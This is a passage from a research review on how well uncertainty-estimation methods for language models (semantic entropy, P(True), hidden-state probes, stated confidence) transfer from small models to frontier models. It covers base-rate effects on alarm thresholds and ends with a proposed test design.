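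Reasoning may explain part of the change between GPT-4.1 and its successors, because GPT-4.1 answers directly and the researchers tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 as reasoning models. Ou and colleagues saw a similar change in a small model, Qwen3-4B. When it reasoned before answering trivia questions, the AUROC of P(True) fell from 0.86 to 0.70, and that of semantic entropy rose from 0.75 to 0.86. Del and colleagues, by contrast, found that stated confidence usually beat agreement in reasoning models, but they mostly used exam and mathematics questions. Results from a small model that reasons may therefore carry over to a frontier model better than results from a larger model that answers directly.

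### Larger models often give better estimates, up to a point

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is the widest survey of model sizes, covering 80 models with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. The researchers computed three scores from a single generation: one based on perplexity, one stated by the model as a number, and one based on the answer's wording. For the wording score, a second model judged how much doubt words such as "probably" and "might" conveyed. The researchers left sampling out of the main tests because of the compute it requires.

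The Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, are the best test of the effect of size because their developer trained them in similar ways. Calibration and AUROC generally improved with size, but the gains levelled off, and the 8-billion-parameter model was competitive with larger ones. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, often performed close to chance. Results from models of about 8 billion parameters are therefore more informative than results from models of 1 or 2 billion.

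Across model families, size and accuracy did not reliably predict the quality of the uncertainty estimates. Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4.1 were among the most accurate models, but their token probabilities gave poor estimates. Qwen3-235B with reasoning was only 67% accurate, about 15 percentage points below GPT-4.1, yet its estimates were among the best on all three scores. Even Qwen3-4B with reasoning gave estimates as good as GPT-4.1's or better.

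### How format errors flatter small models

When uncertainty was rated from the wording of answers, some smaller Qwen3 models had higher AUROC than larger ones. Tao and colleagues traced this to answers that ignored the instructions or left out any expression of confidence. The judging model tended to rate such answers as highly uncertain, and many of them were wrong.

Badly formatted answers can substantially inflate AUROC for a small model. Suppose the model gives 50 right and 50 wrong answers, and 20 of the wrong ones are badly formatted. The judge gives those 20 the highest uncertainty and rates the other 80 at random. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong one is badly formatted 40% of the time, and the judge always ranks that pair correctly. It ranks the other 60% of pairs correctly half the time. The AUROC is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.70, although the score does not help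 distinguish right from wrong among the properly formatted answers.

A larger model that follows the format would lose this advantage, and its uncertainty estimates would appear worse. Studies can avoid the problem by reporting AUROC separately for properly formatted answers, since a program can reject the others without an uncertainty estimate.

### Comparing models at equal accuracy

Hager and colleagues found a sign that estimates get worse as models get larger. They trained probes on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Phi-4 (14 billion parameters). They evaluated the estimates with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability that an answer is right and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better, and always predicting 0.5 gives a score of 0.25.

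On science questions from MMLU-Pro, probes that read the hidden state after the answer had better Brier scores on larger models, falling from 0.42 to 0.39 to 0.27 (lower is better). But accuracy also rose, from 37% to 53% to 68%, and higher accuracy alone can improve an overconfident probe's score. For example, a probe that gives every answer a 95% chance of being right scores 0.57 on a model that is right 37% of the time and 0.29 on one that is right 68% of the time.

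The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on the 780 questions that all three models got right and the 656 that all three got wrong. On this set, the Brier score got worse with each increase in model size. This is weak evidence about the effect of size, because there were only three models, each from a different developer. Hager and colleagues acknowledge that the selection also removes questions of medium difficulty.

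Another possible explanation is the probes' training data. The training questions were so easy that every model got more than 90% right, which left few errors to learn from. Removing all of Llama 8B's errors from the training data worsened its probe's Brier score on GPQA from 0.54 to 0.74. A larger model makes fewer errors on the same easy questions, so its probe may be worse because of the training data rather than because its hidden states contain less information.

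A possible remedy is to train the probe on an impaired copy of the model and then apply it to the intact model. Hager and colleagues impaired the copy with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. For Llama 8B on GPQA, this lowered the Brier score from 0.49 to 0.23, although AUROC fell from 0.69 to 0.62. With this method, the Brier score also stayed about the same across the three model sizes.

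The results of Hager and colleagues are compatible with those of Tao and colleagues because the two studies measured different properties. Tao and colleagues tested scores that need no training and let accuracy vary, while Hager and colleagues tested trained probes at equal accuracy, using a metric that penalizes overconfidence. A larger model's scores could rank its answers better and still be more overconfident.

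### Does the method matter more than the model?

Seifi and colleagues conclude that the method affects AUROC more than the model does. Average AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.74 across methods, but only from 0.67 to 0.75 across models. If this held in general, a method's typical AUROC would be roughly the same on an untested model.

However, the range across methods is wider than the range across models only because it includes some weak methods. The best token-level method averaged 0.67, P(True) 0.71 and Kernel Language Entropy 0.74. That is a spread of 0.07, close to the 0.08 spread across models. P(True) also improves with model size, which its average doesn't show. A careful user would not choose the weakest methods, so the choice of model and the choice among good methods matter about equally here.

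These models were also right only 48% to 71% of the time, much less often than a frontier model is on everyday questions. As a model improves, the errors that remain may be harder to detect. Tan and colleagues found that larger models make fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones. If a small model made 300 errors in 1,000 answers and a larger model made 100, with 60 perfectly consistent errors each, the highest AUROC sampling could reach would be 0.90 for the small model and 0.70 for the larger one.

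Seifi and colleagues found no such decline in models of up to 72 billion parameters. In *Why Don't You Know?*, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.85 for Llama 70B and 0.73 for GPT-4.1, which would fit a decline. But GPT-4.1 made only 28 errors on the 539 questions, so its AUROC has a margin of error of about ±0.1.

### Questions with several valid answers

A model that has learned more can appear less certain. If it has learned four valid answers to a question and gives each a quarter of the time, its semantic entropy is 1.39 nats, the same as if it were guessing among four options. A smaller model that has learned only one of the answers may repeat it every time and have an entropy of 0.

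*Why Don't You Know?* tests this with 539 sets of related questions. Each set has one version with a single right answer and another that accepts any of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." People checked every question, and both versions produced answers of similar length. The table shows AUROC for semantic entropy and for the confidence the model states when shown its answer.

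| Model | Errors, one valid answer | Semantic entropy, one valid answer | Semantic entropy, several | Stated confidence, one valid answer | Stated confidence, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 31.4% | 0.807 | 0.813 | 0.691 | 0.607 |
| Gemma 12B | 31.0% | 0.804 | 0.738 | 0.723 | 0.676 |
| Qwen 14B | 35.3% | 0.767 | 0.761 | 0.793 | 0.701 |
| Llama 70B | 11.5% | 0.847 | 0.648 | 0.819 | 0.519 |
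| GPT-4.1 | 5.2% | 0.731 | 0.620 | 0.921 | 0.625 |

When questions had several valid answers, semantic entropy's score hardly changed for Llama 8B and Qwen 14B, but fell by 0.20 for Llama 70B and 0.11 for GPT-4.1. The study's main measure was the improvement from leaving out uncertain answers. By that measure, all 16 methods did worse on these questions with Gemma 12B, Llama 70B and GPT-4.1, while four did better with Llama 8B and seven with Qwen 14B. Testing only Llama 8B and Qwen 14B could have suggested that several valid answers cause little trouble.

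The researchers suggest that the larger models have learned more of the valid answers and spread their probability over them. The results fit this explanation, but size alone cannot explain them, because Gemma 12B's results worsened on every method and those of the slightly larger Qwen 14B did not. Counting the different valid answers in each model's samples would test the explanation directly. The performance of stated confidence also fell sharply, to near chance for Llama 70B, and the spreading of probability does not obviously explain this drop.

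The study's result for vague questions did hold for frontier models. A third version of each question left out information needed to answer it, such as which building or year it was about. The five models asked for clarification at most 3.5% of the time and otherwise usually picked one interpretation. By the same measure, adding these questions made every method perform worse on all five models and on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6.

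### How many samples a larger model needs

There is little direct evidence on how the number of samples needed changes with model size. Seifi and colleagues found that doubling the number of samples from 5 to 10 raised semantic entropy's AUROC from 0.68 to 0.71, but this is an average over all twelve models.

In theory, the number of generations needed depends on how a model's probability is spread over its answers, which can differ between larger and smaller models. If a larger model can produce more valid answers, there are more meanings to find, and entropy estimated from a given number of generations is biased further downward. If it concentrates more probability on one answer, alternatives appear less often. For example, when a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability 0.6, five generations have a better than 90% chance of including a different answer. When the probability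 is 0.9, it takes 22 generations to reach a 90% chance.

Both changes mean a larger model could need more samples for an equally good estimate. But if most of its errors are wrong answers that it repeats in every sample, extra samples will reveal few of them, and a small N may be the better choice. An N chosen on an 8-billion-parameter model is therefore only a starting point. To choose N for another model, a user can draw 20 generations for each of several hundred questions with known answers, then calculate AUROC from smaller subsets of those generations, as Del and colleagues did.

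### Alarm thresholds and the base rate

A threshold is the least likely of the four conclusions to transfer. Ou and colleagues report that larger models have lower uncertainty scores on every method they tested with open models. They call this an empirical scaling law, but they compared only two pairs of models, Qwen3 with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, all much smaller than frontier models. If the pattern continues at larger sizes, a threshold chosen on a small model will flag fewer of a large model's answers, including fewer of its wrong ones.

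Even a detector that works equally well on both models is less useful when errors are rare. Suppose it flags 70% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers from a model that errs 40% of the time and 1,000 from one that errs 4% of the time.

| | 40% errors | 4% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 280 of 400 | 28 of 40 |
| Correct answers flagged | 120 of 600 | 192 of 960 |
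| Share of alarms that are right | 70% | 13% |
| Share of unflagged answers that are wrong | 20% | 1.5% |

If the model's error rate is π, and the detector flags a fraction s of wrong answers and a fraction f of correct ones, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

At the error rates *Why Don't You Know?* reports for single-answer questions, 66% of the detector's alarms would flag actual errors for Qwen 14B and 16% would for GPT-4.1. The detector's AUROC is 0.75 for both models, because AUROC does not depend on how common errors are. A study could therefore predict a frontier model's AUROC exactly and still mislead readers about how useful the alarms would be.

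For 70% of alarms to be correct when the model gets 4% of answers wrong, the detector would have to flag only 1.25% of correct answers instead of 20%, while still catching 70% of the errors. That is far better than the studies in this field give reason to expect. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would also miss more errors.

Whether a low share of correct alarms matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If an alarm only triggers a database search or a few more samples, 192 false alarms in 1,000 answers may be acceptable. If a doctor or lawyer has to review every flagged answer, reading nearly eight answers for each error found may cost too much. Users of the better model are still much safer, because only 12 of its unflagged answers are wrong, compared with 120 for the weaker model.

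Seifi and colleagues tested whether a threshold transfers between question sets, but not between models. For each model and method, they chose one threshold from a mixture of answers and applied it to every benchmark. The share of correct decisions, meaning wrong answers flagged and right answers left alone, ranged from 62% to 72% across models and was higher for stronger ones. But flagging no answers at all would give a share equal to the model's accuracy, which was as high as 71%. Much of the improvement in stronger models may therefore come from their answering more questions correctly rather than from better detection of wrong answers.

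Setting a new threshold also takes about ten times as much grading at a 4% error rate as at 40%, because errors are rarer.

### Open-weight models near the frontier

Reliance on small models may soon matter less, because anyone with enough hardware can now read the hidden states of an open-weight model close to the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

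Other measures give a larger gap. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions are not published. Private benchmarks are probably more relevant to uncertainty estimation, which is most useful for questions a model has not seen in training.

Hardware remains a serious obstacle to testing the largest open-weight models. According to the investor Tunguz (2026), the open-weight model Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, the weights take up 5,600 gigabytes and would need 59 GPUs of the kind Zhao and colleagues used. At 4 bits, they would still need 15. Lower precision probably does little harm to the estimates. Tao and colleagues found that it usually changed the results for Qwen3 models by less than 5%, with larger effects in smaller models.

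Uncertainty research has made little use of such models so far. The closest examples are from the previous generation. Tao and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-405B, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek models, but their main experiments did not include sampling or probes. Ou and colleagues sampled from DeepSeek-V3 but did not use its internals. On average, their methods worked better on DeepSeek-V3 than on the small models for trivia and school mathematics, but worse for programming. These studies leave open whether a probe or Logit Magnitude can replace ten samples from a model near the frontier.

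Testing white-box methods on these models would answer the objection that the methods have been tried only on weak models. The results would not show how a particular closed model behaves, because a model's accuracy poorly predicts the quality of its uncertainty estimates. Using an open model as a proxy for a closed one therefore requires caution.

### A test that would settle the question

A convincing test would use results from smaller models to predict the results for a large model before anyone ran it. Researchers could start with two families of open models, each with at least four sizes trained in similar ways. They would measure how the results change with size, publish predictions for a near-frontier open model, and then test it. They could then test a closed frontier model with methods that need only its text output.

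Each model would answer the same questions 20 times with reasoning switched on. The questions should include some with several valid answers and some on which models often repeat the same mistake. Researchers could use the answers to calculate self-consistency, discrete semantic entropy and stated confidence for every model, and add perplexity, P(True) and probes for the open models. They should report badly formatted answers separately.

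The comparison also needs a second set of questions for each model, chosen so that every model errs about 20% of the time. Holding the error rate constant would show whether the estimates themselves get better or worse, while the shared questions would show what users gain from an estimate in practice. Choosing harder questions for stronger models would match the error rates and, unlike Hager and colleagues' selection, keep questions of medium difficulty.

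Each of the four conclusions needs its own criterion, fixed in advance:

| Conclusion | Evidence that it transfers |
|---|---|
| Ranking of methods | The best method on the smaller models is within 0.02 AUROC of the best on the large one |
| AUROC level | The predicted AUROC is within 0.05 of the measured one |
| Number of samples | The smallest N that comes within 0.01 of the AUROC at N = 20 is about the same |
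| Threshold | The smaller model's threshold flags similar shares of wrong and correct answers on the large model |

The limits in this table are judgement calls, but they should be no tighter than the data can support. With 200 errors among 4,000 answers, an AUROC of about 0.75 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.04, so confirming a gap of 0.02 between two methods may require more questions, even if both methods are tested on the same answers.

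A well-funded group could afford such a test. At Fable 5.2's list prices, generating 20 answers to each of 4,000 questions would cost about $13,400, or half that with the batch discount, assuming 1,000 prompt tokens and 4,000 output tokens per generation. Running a near-frontier open model and grading thousands of difficult answers could easily cost more.

If the predictions held for both the large open model and the closed one, researchers could keep using small models for most of their work and check only occasionally on frontier models. If they held for the open model but not the closed one, differences in training would be the likely cause, and each closed model would need its own tests. If they failed for both, researchers could still use small models to find mechanisms and mistakes in a method, but not to advise users on which method to choose or how far to trust it.
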